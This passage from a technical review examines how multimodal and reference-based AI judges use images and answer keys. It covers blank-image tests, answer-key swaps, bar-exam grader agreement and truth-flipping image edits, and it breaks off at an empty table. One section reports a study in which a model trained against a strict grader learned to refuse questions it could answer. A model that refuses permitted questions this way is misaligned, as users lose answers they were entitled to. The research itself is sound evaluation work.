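| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

All five did worse than chance where people preferred the less informative answer. This also explains the fall to around 55% on balanced pairs, since the average of GPT-4o's 85.3% and 26.3% is 55.8%.

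Length explains some of the gap. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answers without adding information, then kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

Remaining labeling errors would also inflate the gap, because mislabeled pairs tend to fall into the smaller group. But if 5% of all labels were wrong, mislabeled pairs would make up only about a tenth of that group, far too few to lower accuracy to 26%.

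A better objection is that the judges were partly following their instructions. A typical judging prompt lists accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and a judge can assess most of these from the text alone. However, the people who labeled the pairs used similar criteria and still preferred the less informative answer in these cases.

The judges gave detail too much weight, but two of Zou and colleagues' other results suggest that the image did influence them. On both benchmarks, the image helped every judge more in pairs where the informative answer was wrong. Informativeness bias was also up to 18.6 points stronger when the judge had no image.

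This is compatible with a tiny Image Reliance Score, because the image can help on some pairs and hurt on others, and these effects partly cancel in the average. Suppose the more informative answer is the preferred one in 68% of pairs, the image adds 2 points of accuracy overall, and removing it increases the bias by 18.6 points. Then the image must raise accuracy by about 15 points where the informative answer is wrong and lower it by about 4 points where that answer is right.

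### Making the judge correct the answers first

Zou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a two-step procedure called BIRCH. The judge first checks both answers against the image, corrects mistakes, and removes unsupported claims, noting why. For example, it might change "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and add that the exact model can't be confirmed. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference and compares the original answers with it.

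BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. It rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where the less informative answer was preferred, and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the other pairs. Since the model and the images were the same, the judge was already capable of much of the accuracy it had been missing.

The extra step alone doesn't explain the gain. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer to the question and used it as the reference, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose only to 31.8%, and accuracy on the other pairs fell to 80.7%. GPT-4o left many valid details out of its answer, then penalized responses that included them.

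BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison in one measurement, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong in more than half of the misleading pairs. The correction step sometimes misses a mistake. In one case, the reference repeated an answer's claim that a TikTok star had 5.2 million likes, when the chart showed 5,200 million.

BIRCH also complicates a removal test. An auditor who blanks the image only in the second step may find that few verdicts change, because the reference already describes what the image showed. The auditor has to blank the image in both steps and treat the whole procedure as the grader.

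### Nine changes and two scores

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models as judges on 1,804 samples, with images from 29 existing datasets. Each judge scored one response at a time from 1 to 10. They evaluated the judges by comparing the scores each gave the same response before and after a change to the input, without using accuracy.

Five of the nine changes should lower the score. The researchers replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, did both at once, swapped in an unrelated question, or swapped in an unrelated image. The other four should leave the score alone: adding a description of the image to the question, attaching an unrelated image to a text-only task, altering the image's appearance, and writing words from the question onto it. (One of these isn't always harmless. The alterations include mirroring, which could change the right answer to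 a question about left and right.)

For the first five changes, the researchers calculate *Bias-Deviation*. If the original score is y and the new score is y′, then for one case

Bias-Deviation = max(y – y′, 0) / (y – 1)

This is the drop in the score as a share of the largest possible drop. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5. The researchers average this over all cases except those that started at 1, which can't fall. A higher average is better.

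For the four harmless changes, they calculate *Bias-Conformity*:

Bias-Conformity = 1 – |y – y′| / max(y – 1, 10 – y)

This measures how little the score moved in either direction, and higher is again better. The same fall from 9 to 5 gives 1 – 4/8, which is also 0.5. A rise from 5 to 9 gives 1 – 4/5, or 0.2, whereas its Bias-Deviation is 0.

Bias-Deviation is relative to the starting score, so a fall from 3 to 1 counts as a full 1.0, the same as a fall from 9 to 1.

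The models differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro had a Bias-Deviation of 0.912 with a black image and 0.955 with an unrelated one, while GPT-5.1 had 0.192 and 0.296. For a response that originally scored 9, GPT-5.1's figures correspond to new scores of about 7.5 and 6.6, and Gemini 3 Pro's to scores below 2. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model for its time, had only 0.276 and 0.337, so general ability doesn't guarantee a high Bias-Deviation.

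Averaged over all the models, Bias-Deviation was 0.287 with a black image and 0.516 with an unrelated one. The judges penalized a mismatched image more readily than a missing one.

A judge may note the mismatch and still not act on it. In one case, the question asked the model to add up figures in a financial report and compare the sum with the reported budget. The researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this didn't affect the task, then checked whether the response was internally consistent.

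Six of the models came in versions with and without "thinking", meaning that the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Black image: without thinking | With thinking | Unrelated image: without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 | 0.680 | 0.973 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.445 | 0.556 | 0.862 | 0.905 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.278 | 0.291 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
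| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.113 | 0.391 | 0.585 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.648 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.336 | 0.177 | 0.622 | 0.529 |

Thinking helped five of the six judges when the image was black, but only two when it was unrelated. Lee and colleagues say that thinking generally makes judges more reliable, which is true of the average over all nine changes but not of the unrelated image. They also give two figures for Qwen3-VL-8B with thinking and an unrelated image, 0.529 and 0.214, apparently because one of their tables has two columns switched. Thinking lowers the score whichever figure is right.

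Each change has only about 200 cases, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Counting only the drops

Bias-Deviation counts every rise in the score as zero, so random rises can't cancel out random drops. A grader that ignores the image and gives each response a 7 or a 9 at random will give a 9 with the original image and a 7 with the black one a quarter of the time. Each of these cases contributes 2/8 and the rest contribute nothing, so the grader's Bias-Deviation is about 0.06 when it should be 0.

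The problem gets worse with more noise. A grader that scores every response with a random whole number from 1 to 10 would have a Bias-Deviation of 0.30, which is slightly above GPT-5.1's result with an unrelated image and above the average for all models with a black image.

The models were much steadier than the random grader, which would have a Bias-Conformity of about 0.53. None of them fell below 0.73 on any of the harmless changes. Gemini 3 Pro had both a high Bias-Deviation and a Bias-Conformity of about 0.89 or more, so noise can't explain its result.

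Noise may, however, explain nearly all of the lowest Bias-Deviation values. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had a variance of 0.5 between runs. If this noise was roughly bell-shaped and the model's typical score was 8, noise alone would produce a Bias-Deviation of about 0.06. The measured value with a black image was 0.049.

Ignoring rises in score can also hide real use of the image. Suppose the response to the bicycle question is "June, with 70 rentals", and a grader gives it a 2 because the chart shows otherwise. When the chart is blacked out, nothing contradicts the response, and the grader raises its score to 6. The grader used the chart, but this case adds zero to its Bias-Deviation.

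Both problems have simple remedies. The auditor can calculate Bias-Deviation for two runs with the original image and subtract the result. The auditor can also report rises and falls separately, for both right and wrong responses.

### A blank image is an unusual input

A grader could give a score of 1 whenever the image is black, and otherwise ignore the image and judge only the wording of the response. Its Bias-Deviation with a black image would be a perfect 1.0, although it has never read a chart. Another grader could have a Bias-Deviation of 0 even if it checks every chart carefully, because it gives the response the benefit of the doubt when it finds no chart.

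Blanking the image shows how a grader behaves without the evidence, which can differ from how it uses the evidence normally. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a blank image can itself bias a judgment.

Real judges do seem to have such rules. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, blanking the image made 11 judges reject wrong answers more often, but it made them reject right answers more often too:

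| | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.6% | 59.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 25.9% | 54.3% |
| Difference | 16.7 points | 5.6 points |

A general rise in rejections seems to reflect a rule about missing images. The rule varies by judge, and Gemma 3 27B rejected fewer answers of both kinds when the image was blank.

The bottom row is more informative about use. If a grader merely becomes stricter, it rejects more right and wrong answers alike, and the difference between the two rates may hardly move. Here the difference shrank by two-thirds, so the judges had been getting something from the content of the images. (Differences between percentages also shrink when both are near 0 or 100, so the researchers checked with a measure from signal detection theory that allows for this. It was lower with the blank image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type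 of explanation.)

Prompts can also change the rule a judge uses to score. When Lee and colleagues told judges to inspect the question, the image and the response one by one before scoring, GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation with a black image rose from 0.111 to 0.372. The test can't show whether the model began to use images more in general or only became more likely to detect and penalize a missing one.

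Three judges could answer "N/A" if a response was impossible to assess, but they still scored most responses when the image was black. GPT-5 mini declined in 9% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 16% and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 5%. When the question was missing as well, the first two declined about nine times out of ten, so their low rates with only the image missing weren't due to an inability to use the option.

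An unrelated image avoids some of these problems because it looks like ordinary input. But a grader may also have a rule for pictures that obviously don't belong, such as a photograph of elephants beside a question about bicycle rentals. The choice between a blank image and an unrelated one can greatly affect the results. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, four proprietary judges changed more verdicts for a blank image than for an unrelated one, while four open-weight judges did the reverse.

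The closer the replacement is to the original, the less likely it is to trigger a rule about blank or irrelevant pictures. For the bicycle question, the auditor could use another shop's rental chart with the same months and style but a peak in June. A grader that rejects "May, with 70 rentals" after this swap can't be relying on such a rule. The auditor could then keep the original chart and change only the bar that decides the answer.

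## Withholding or swapping the answer key

An answer key is simpler evidence than an image because the grader only has to compare two pieces of text. But a grader often knows the answer already. If the key to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra" and the grader accepts "Canberra", it may have compared the response with the key or relied on its *stored knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training. Withholding the key doesn't show which it did, because a grader that normally follows the key may fall back on stored knowledge and give the same verdict.

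Withholding the key shows how much the grader needs it. In an exploratory run on questions with one correct answer each, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 0.645 with no evidence and 0.919 with the key. A reference did not help a judge check summaries of articles, where many different outputs are acceptable. The judge scored 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.565 with no evidence. The need for a key also depends on the grader. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges struggle on questions they cannot answer themselves, and that a weak judge with good keys agreed with people more than a stronger judge with model-written keys did.

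The auditor can change the key to "Sydney" to test whether the grader follows the key or relies on its own knowledge. A grader that follows the key will accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra", and one that relies on its own knowledge will do the opposite.

### Two keys and two answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this test on thirteen judges. (They are a different group from the Lee, Park and Im of *MM-JudgeBias*.) They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and about 450 from FreshQA. For each question, they had a model write one answer that agreed with the original key and one that agreed with a swapped key. Every judge then graded both answers under both keys:

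| Key | Answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "The capital is Canberra" | Correct |
| Canberra | "The capital is Sydney" | Incorrect |
| Sydney | "The capital is Canberra" | Incorrect |
| Sydney | "The capital is Sydney" | Correct |

A *random swap* replaces the correct answer with another of the same type from the same set of questions. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, one random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. A *plausible swap* uses a mistake someone might make, such as naming another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, and the researchers kept only those that all thirteen judges said were wrong when asked.

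Accuracy under a key is the share of right verdicts, averaged over the two answers. The researchers' main measure is the gap:

gap = accuracy under the original key – accuracy under the swapped key

The gap needs reading alongside the two accuracies, because a grader that accepts everything scores 50% under both keys and has a gap of zero. It also helps to work out what some simple rules would score, assuming that the grader always knows the true answer:

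| The grader accepts an answer if it... | Original key | Swapped key | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the key | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| is true | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| matches the key and is true | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| matches the key or is true | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Only the second rule ignores the key. Under the third, the key can make the grader reject a true answer but can't make it accept a false one. The reverse is true under the fourth. The third and fourth rules both have a swapped-key accuracy of 50%, so that figure alone does not show that a grader is guessing or ignoring the key.

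### The results on science questions

The gaps were largest for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns below come from the researchers' breakdown by answer. A grader that followed the key perfectly would have 0% and 100% in those columns.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepted the true answer against the swapped key | Accepted the answer that matched the swapped key |
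|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 25.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 8.2% | 98.8% |

(For the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, the breakdown implies a swapped-key accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the 85.2% reported.)

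Llama-3.3-70B comes closest to relying on stored knowledge. Its two error rates under the swapped key, 57.9% and 69.7%, add up to more than 100%, so it must have made both errors on at least 27% of the questions, accepting the true answer and rejecting the one that matched the key.

GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted about 96% of the true answers under the original key and only 14.5% under the swapped one, so the key changed its verdict on at least four-fifths of them. But its acceptance of the false answers rose only from 2.4% to 14.0% when the key supported them. This is close to the third rule, which requires an answer to match the key and be true. GPT-4o usually rejected true answers that contradicted the key but seldom accepted false answers that matched it, so Lee and colleagues' description of judges as disregarding the key when it conflicts with their knowledge is too strong for this model.

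The two versions of Qwen-3-4B have similar accuracies, 54.7% and 58.3%, but the ordinary version rejected most answers of both kinds, while the thinking version accepted most of both. An auditor who looked only at the gap would miss this difference.

### Conflict or absurdity?

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' reliance on stored knowledge. To test this, they took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original key and made that answer the new key. The gap fell almost to zero. They conclude that judges can reliably compare an answer with a key that doesn't contradict their stored knowledge.

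The result also counts against the simplest version of their explanation. In these cases, the original key contradicts the judge's own answers. A judge that relied only on its beliefs would score 0% under the original key and 100% under a key that matched its own answers, a gap of –100 points. A gap near zero means that the judges did about as well under a key they disagreed with as under one they agreed with. Perhaps they held these beliefs weakly, since they had got the questions wrong, or recognized the right answer once they saw it.

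The strength of the belief seems to matter. FreshQA labels questions by how quickly their answers go out of date, and the gap was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Every judge also had a larger gap when the name swapped into the key was well known. The researchers replaced people in the key with one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia traffic or one of the 50 with the least. One explanation is that a model knows enough about Elizabeth II to be sure she wasn't a World Cup goalkeeper, but knows little about Izumi Iimura.

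But a famous name in the wrong place is also more obviously absurd, which may explain much of the effect. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 94% of the answers that matched a plausible swapped key, compared with 30% for random swaps. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% with plausible swaps and 14.0% with random ones. Llama-3.3-70B had judged every one of those plausible keys to be wrong, so it marked answers as correct that it had already judged false.

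This may be why SciQ gave the worst results. Few SciQ answers are names of people, and many are ordinary nouns such as "volcanoes", so a random swap can produce a key that doesn't make sense as an answer. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, where a swapped name still leaves a sensible sentence, and its gaps were much smaller. Lee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models know stable scientific facts especially well.

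### Changing the prompt

The standard prompt in these tests calls the key the "gold target" and defines correct answers by their agreement with it. The tests also covered four variations with GPT-4o. The first told the model to use only the key and not its own knowledge, and the second included worked examples with swapped keys. The third asked the model to reason before giving a verdict, and the fourth took a majority vote over several such verdicts.

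| Prompt | SciQ gap, random | SciQ gap, plausible | PopQA gap, random | PopQA gap, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason first, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction removed about 30% of the gap for random swaps and hardly any for plausible ones. Having the model reason first nearly eliminated the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA but widened it for random swaps on SciQ. A gap of 66.2 means accuracy under the swapped key was at most 33.8%, so GPT-4o must have accepted the true answer and rejected the one that matched the swapped key on at least 32% of the questions. It could have got its 49.8% under the standard prompt while doing this on almost none of them.

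The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning changed the judge's verdict from right to wrong. In all of them, the judge explicitly appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the key was wrong, that the answer repeated the error, and that the enemy should be Shere Khan. These cases show how the judge overrode the key, but not how often, because the researchers selected only cases that had gone wrong.

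### Does capability help?

Lee and colleagues say that the problem persists as models become more capable, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that it persists as models get larger. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap for Qwen-2.5 rose from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama-3.1, it fell only from 48.0 points at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion.

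GPT-5 is an exception, with a gap of at most 2.8 points on all four question sets and with both kinds of swap. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B cut the SciQ gap from 49.3 to 13.8 points, but the thinking version of the 4B model cut it only from 44.3 to 40.0. Training a model to reason seems to help if the model is large enough. Prompting GPT-4o to reason did not have the same effect, so the training probably matters more than the extra text.

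GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and today's strongest judges are newer than any in this test. They may well follow an odd key when the task calls for it. But the other eleven judges all had gaps of at least 40 points on SciQ with random swaps, so an auditor can't assume that an older or cheaper grader will follow such a key.

### When the grader knows nothing about the answer

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested graders on a task where knowledge from training is little help. An AI agent booking a rental car has to pass the right vehicle ID to the booking system, and the grader has to decide whether the ID is right. No model learns in training which of several nine-digit numbers belongs to a particular car.

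Four judges received a written reference that stated the expected value, then the same text with a wrong value in its place. On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the swap lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58. The judges included Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, so they were not all very strong models.

The judges were harder to mislead on a third benchmark, where the researchers used rules to generate the wrong values. Acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points. A judge can still resist a bad reference if the value itself looks wrong.

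An auditor who tests a grader only on obscure facts may conclude that it follows the key, and miss that it overrides the key on familiar facts. A good test includes both kinds of question, with separate results for each. It also includes a control edit that leaves the answer unchanged, such as rewording the key from "Canberra" to "the city of Canberra".

### Is it a fault to reject an absurd key?

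A person who found "Bing Russell" in the answer key to a question about *The Jungle Book* would probably assume a clerical error. Real keys contain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. If the grader's job is to check whether answers are true, rejecting a bad key is sensible. Ideally, the grader would also report the conflict so that someone could correct the key.

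A grader also should not compare words too literally. It needs some knowledge to recognize that two different answers mean the same thing. In one audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based programs had rejected, 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. Language models can also reject answers wrongly. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) graded legal answers against an agency's official ones. In 10.8% of cases, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, for example because it was consistent with the key but less specific.

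Overriding the key becomes a fault when the key defines what counts as correct. The grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders that receive a reference, tells the judge not to verify the answer itself and to rely only on the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes a prompt that asks only which of two outputs is more similar to the reference. A company's refund policy may differ from the usual one, and the holder of an office may have changed since the model's training. In both cases the key can look wrong to the grader and be right. (Source documents can conflict with stored knowledge in the same way when a grader checks facts.)

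A grader that overrides the answer key replaces it with its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) set this up deliberately by having judges answer each question first and use their answer as the reference. The judges graded better on questions they could answer and worse on the others, where they penalized responses that might have been correct.

These errors can spread when a grader's verdicts are used to train another model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer short questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a strict grader that had no answer key, the model learned to say "I don't know" for 98% of the questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, whose answers it had known before training. The grader had rejected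 eleven of the twelve correct answers to such questions in the training data. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct, and its threshold for acceptance was above 98%.

To check that these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. The model refused 31% of the capitals when none of the twelve were rejections, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. When they trained it with a judge that could see the key, it refused none, but only because the judge followed the key over its own judgment.

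### Agreement among judges of a bar exam

Researchers sometimes measure how a key affects agreement between graders instead of how it affects each grader's verdicts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* did this with the same three judges and 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam that it had used to measure re-run noise. Each judge normally received the question, the official grading regulation, the examiners' model answer and the essay. The study then withheld either the regulation or the model answer and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

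| Graders | Material | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI judges | Everything | 0.77 |
| Three AI judges | No regulation | 0.57 |
| Three AI judges | No model answer | 0.47 |
| Three human examiners | Everything | 0.36 |

The three models used as judges scored 20, 20 and 16 out of 30 when they took the exam themselves, so they could not reliably work out the law without the model answer. When it was withheld, each judge may have compared the essays with its own interpretation of the law, which would explain why the judges agreed less.

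But a fall in agreement is weaker evidence of use than a change in each judge's verdicts. Agreement can stay the same when every verdict changes. If three judges all give three essays 8, 6 and 4 with the model answer and 5, 3 and 1 without it, they agree perfectly both times, although every score has fallen by 3 points. Agreement can also fall because only one judge has changed its scores, and alpha doesn't show which one.

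The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the original 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91. That range includes the 0.57 found without the regulation, and the 0.47 found without the model answer is just below it. The study gives no interval for either drop.

Its figures for individual scores are more direct. Withholding the model answer moved one score by 3.5 points out of 10, and withholding the regulation raised GPT-5.4 Pro's average by 0.87. Repeated runs also changed some scores, but usually by much less than 3.5 points.

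Swapping the model answer would provide stronger evidence. In one question, a supplier sells refrigerators to a company's former directors, and the model answer concludes that the company has to pay. An auditor could rewrite it to conclude that the company doesn't have to pay. Under the regulation, an essay with good reasoning gets 7 or 8 points if its conclusion matches the model answer and 2 to 4 if it doesn't. A judge that follows the model answer should therefore give a well-reasoned essay that concludes the company has to pay 3 to 6 fewer points after the swap. The auditor could check this for each judge separately.

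## Editing an image so that the right verdict changes

A truth-flipping edit changes one detail of an image so that the right verdict on a response reverses. Suppose a response says that June was the shop's busiest month, with 90 bicycle rentals. This is wrong, because June's bar in the original chart is at 55. If someone redraws the bar at 90, the response becomes right, and a grader that reads the chart should switch from "incorrect" to "correct".

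Khanbayov and Kurban built a procedure called GroundJudge around such edits and ran it on nine graders. They found that a grader can read ordinary images fairly well and still fail to respond to many of the edits, which makes it seem unable to see the images when it can. To address this, they take a second measurement on the unedited image.

### Building a case

GroundJudge builds each case in four steps:

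1. Write a correct response that includes its working, and check it against the known answer. For the bicycle chart, this could be "May reaches 70 and June 55, so May was busiest."
2. Plant one visual error by changing a single claim about the image, and keep the rest of the text consistent with it: "May reaches 70 and June 90, so June was busiest."
3. Edit the image so that the planted claim becomes true, here by raising June's bar to 90.
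4. Make a harmless control by re-encoding the original image without changing its content.

The grader then scores the response containing the planted error against the original image, the edited image and the re-encoded image. It also scores the correct response against the original image. The question, instructions and settings stay the same throughout.

The third step is the hardest because a program has to locate the right part of the image before it can redraw a bar or highlight a different state on a map. For one set of bar charts, Khanbayov and Kurban started with 62 candidates, and only 16 passed all their automatic checks.

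Editing a photograph usually requires an image-editing model. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a method for multiple-choice questions. A model picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true. The model must reject options that would leave two plausible answers, depend on tiny details, or need a different camera angle. The editing step succeeded in 87% of 5,079 attempts.

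An edited image may not show the change the auditor asked for. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 54.5% of 936 candidate images passed the researchers' checks. The pass rate was 89% for changes of color but 36% for changes in the number of objects. Khanbayov and Kurban had trouble even with color. They dropped one set of photographs in which 30 of 100 edits still failed after seven rounds of fixes. In 16 of the failures, the new color was too faint to notice, and in 7 the scene contained a second copy of the edited object.

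The grader should see each version of the image in a separate conversation. In *VisualFLIP*, models answered the same question about an original image and an edited one. When the two images came in separate conversations, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its answer in 6.8% of the pairs where it got at least one image right. When the edited image came second in the same conversation, it stuck to its first answer 39.2% of the time. (The two figures have slightly different denominators.)

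### The Verdict Grounding Score

The main result is the *Verdict Grounding Score*:

Verdict Grounding Score = flip rate under the truth-flipping edit – flip rate under the harmless control

Suppose the verdict changes in 46 of 100 cases after the edit and in 4 of 100 after the re-encoding. The score is 0.46 – 0.04 = 0.42. The subtraction removes changes unrelated to the content of the image. A blind grader scores 0, and a grader that always gives the right verdict scores 1.

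A score of 0.42 does not mean that the grader uses the image 42% of the time. Suppose a grader correctly reads June's bar as 55 in the original chart but still reads it as 55 after the edit. It rejects the claim of 90 both times, so its verdict doesn't change, just as a blind grader's wouldn't.

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the flip rate under the edit can't exceed the share of cases in which the grader's *reading*, the value it uses to reach its verdict, changes. If the grader doesn't detect the taller bar, or detects it but gives more weight to something else, the reading stays the same and the score is low.

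### Measuring detection on the original image

To tell these graders apart, the auditor also measures the *detection rate*, which Khanbayov and Kurban abbreviate as GEDR. This is the share of cases in which the grader scores the correct response above the one with the planted error when it grades both on the unedited image. Measuring it needs no extra material, because both responses already exist.

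Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They made altered copies of correct responses by planting errors in details such as color, number and position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct response to the altered one in 69.5% of pairs. The judges they tested were more accurate, at above 80%, when the altered response also contained faulty reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone. The planted error should therefore be one that a judge can detect only by looking at the image.

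The detection rate and the grounding score together give an estimate of how many edits the grader missed. The calculation assumes that every edit works as intended, and it makes four assumptions about the grader:

1. The image affects the verdict only through whether the grader's reading of one detail matches the response. A match always gets a better verdict than a mismatch.
2. The grader scores both responses on the same scale, so neither gains an advantage from its wording.
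3. When the grader misreads the original image, it never arrives at exactly the planted value.
4. Any randomness in the grader is the same for every version of the image.

In the original chart, June's bar is at 55. If the grader reads it as 55, the correct response matches and the one with the planted error doesn't, so the correct response scores higher. If the grader reads it as 60, neither response matches and they tie. The detection rate therefore equals the share of original images that the grader reads correctly.

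This test keeps the response with the planted error and edits the chart to show 90, the value the response claims. On the original chart, the claim doesn't match the grader's reading, whether that is 55 or 60. On the edited chart, it matches only if the grader reads 90. The verdict changes in exactly those cases, so the flip rate equals the share of edited images that the grader reads correctly.

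The grounding score is this flip rate minus the control flip rate. Adding the control flip rate back gives the share of edited images read correctly, and subtracting that from the detection rate gives

missed-edit rate = detection rate – Verdict Grounding Score – control flip rate

If the detection rate in the example is 0.70, the missed-edit rate is 0.70 − 0.42 − 0.04 = 0.24. The grader read 70% of the original images correctly but only 46% of the edited ones.

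The control flip rate cancels out of this formula because the grounding score already subtracts it, so the missed-edit rate is 0.70 − 0.46 = 0.24. If assumption 4 fails and 4 of the 46 flips were random, the grader read only 42 of the edited images, and the missed-edit rate is 0.28.

The rate is also a net figure. Suppose the grader had misread the originals for 10 of the 46 edited images it read correctly. It then read both versions correctly in 36 cases, so it missed 34 edits after reading the original correctly. The formula still gives 24, because the 10 cases in the other direction offset 10 of the 34 misses.

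### When a low score is a false alarm

Under these assumptions, the grounding score can't be higher than the detection rate if editing never makes a detail easier to read. But it can understate how well a grader reads ordinary images, so an auditor who rejects every grader with a low score may discard some that work. The detection rate is closer to what most users care about, because a grader in normal use sees unedited images.

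Khanbayov and Kurban call a low score a false alarm if the detection rate is higher than a blind grader could achieve. A blind grader judges only from the wording, so if the wording doesn't show which response is correct, it is equally likely to score either one higher. It will therefore favor the correct response in 40% of cases if it ties in 20%, and in 50% if it never ties, so a detection rate above 50% rules out a blind grader.

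In practice, the wording may partly reveal the right verdict, so the auditor should measure the threshold by running the test without images. Khanbayov and Kurban did this with five open-weight judges. Without images, detection rates ranged from 0% to 51% on one set of charts, and from 36% to 64% on the map questions, even though they had already corrected the wording of those questions to remove clues. For the maps, 64% is a safer threshold than 50%.

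The detection rate also has to exceed the threshold by more than chance would explain. A blind grader whose true rate is 50% could score 60% on 100 cases, or about 75% on 16 cases.

If both the score and the detection rate are low, the test can't show whether the grader is blind or just reads these particular images badly.

The false-alarm rule allows for lucky guesses, but the missed-edit formula assumes that a grader that can't read the image scores both responses equally. Suppose the grader in the example read only 40 of the original images and guessed right on half of the other 60. Its detection rate would still be 0.70, but it read 46 of the edited images, so there would be no sign that editing made them harder to read.

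If the grader guesses on unread images as it does with no image at all, the usual correction for guessing gives the share of originals it read:

share of originals read = (detection rate – blind rate) / (1 – blind rate)

This is (0.70 – 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 with a blind rate of 0.5, and 0.70 with a blind rate of 0. The missed-edit rate in the example could be 0.24 or about zero, depending on how the grader behaves when it can't read the image. An auditor needs each grader's blind rate to calculate its missed-edit rate.

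### Nine judges on four datasets

Khanbayov and Kurban used four datasets of very different sizes:

| Dataset | Cases | What the planted error concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 100 | The value of a bar in a chart |
| HallusionBench | 104 | A yes-or-no fact about an image, often one that misleads models |
| MathVista | 16 | A yes-or-no comparison between bars |
| ScienceQA | 22 | The capital of the state highlighted on a US map |

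Nine judges and four datasets make 36 combinations. The researchers based their main conclusions on the 18 that used ChartQA or HallusionBench, because the other two datasets were very small. People had also checked 50 edits from each of the two larger datasets and found no failures.

| Judge | ChartQA: detection rate | Grounding score | Missed-edit rate | HallusionBench: detection rate | Grounding score |
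|---|---|---|---|---|---|
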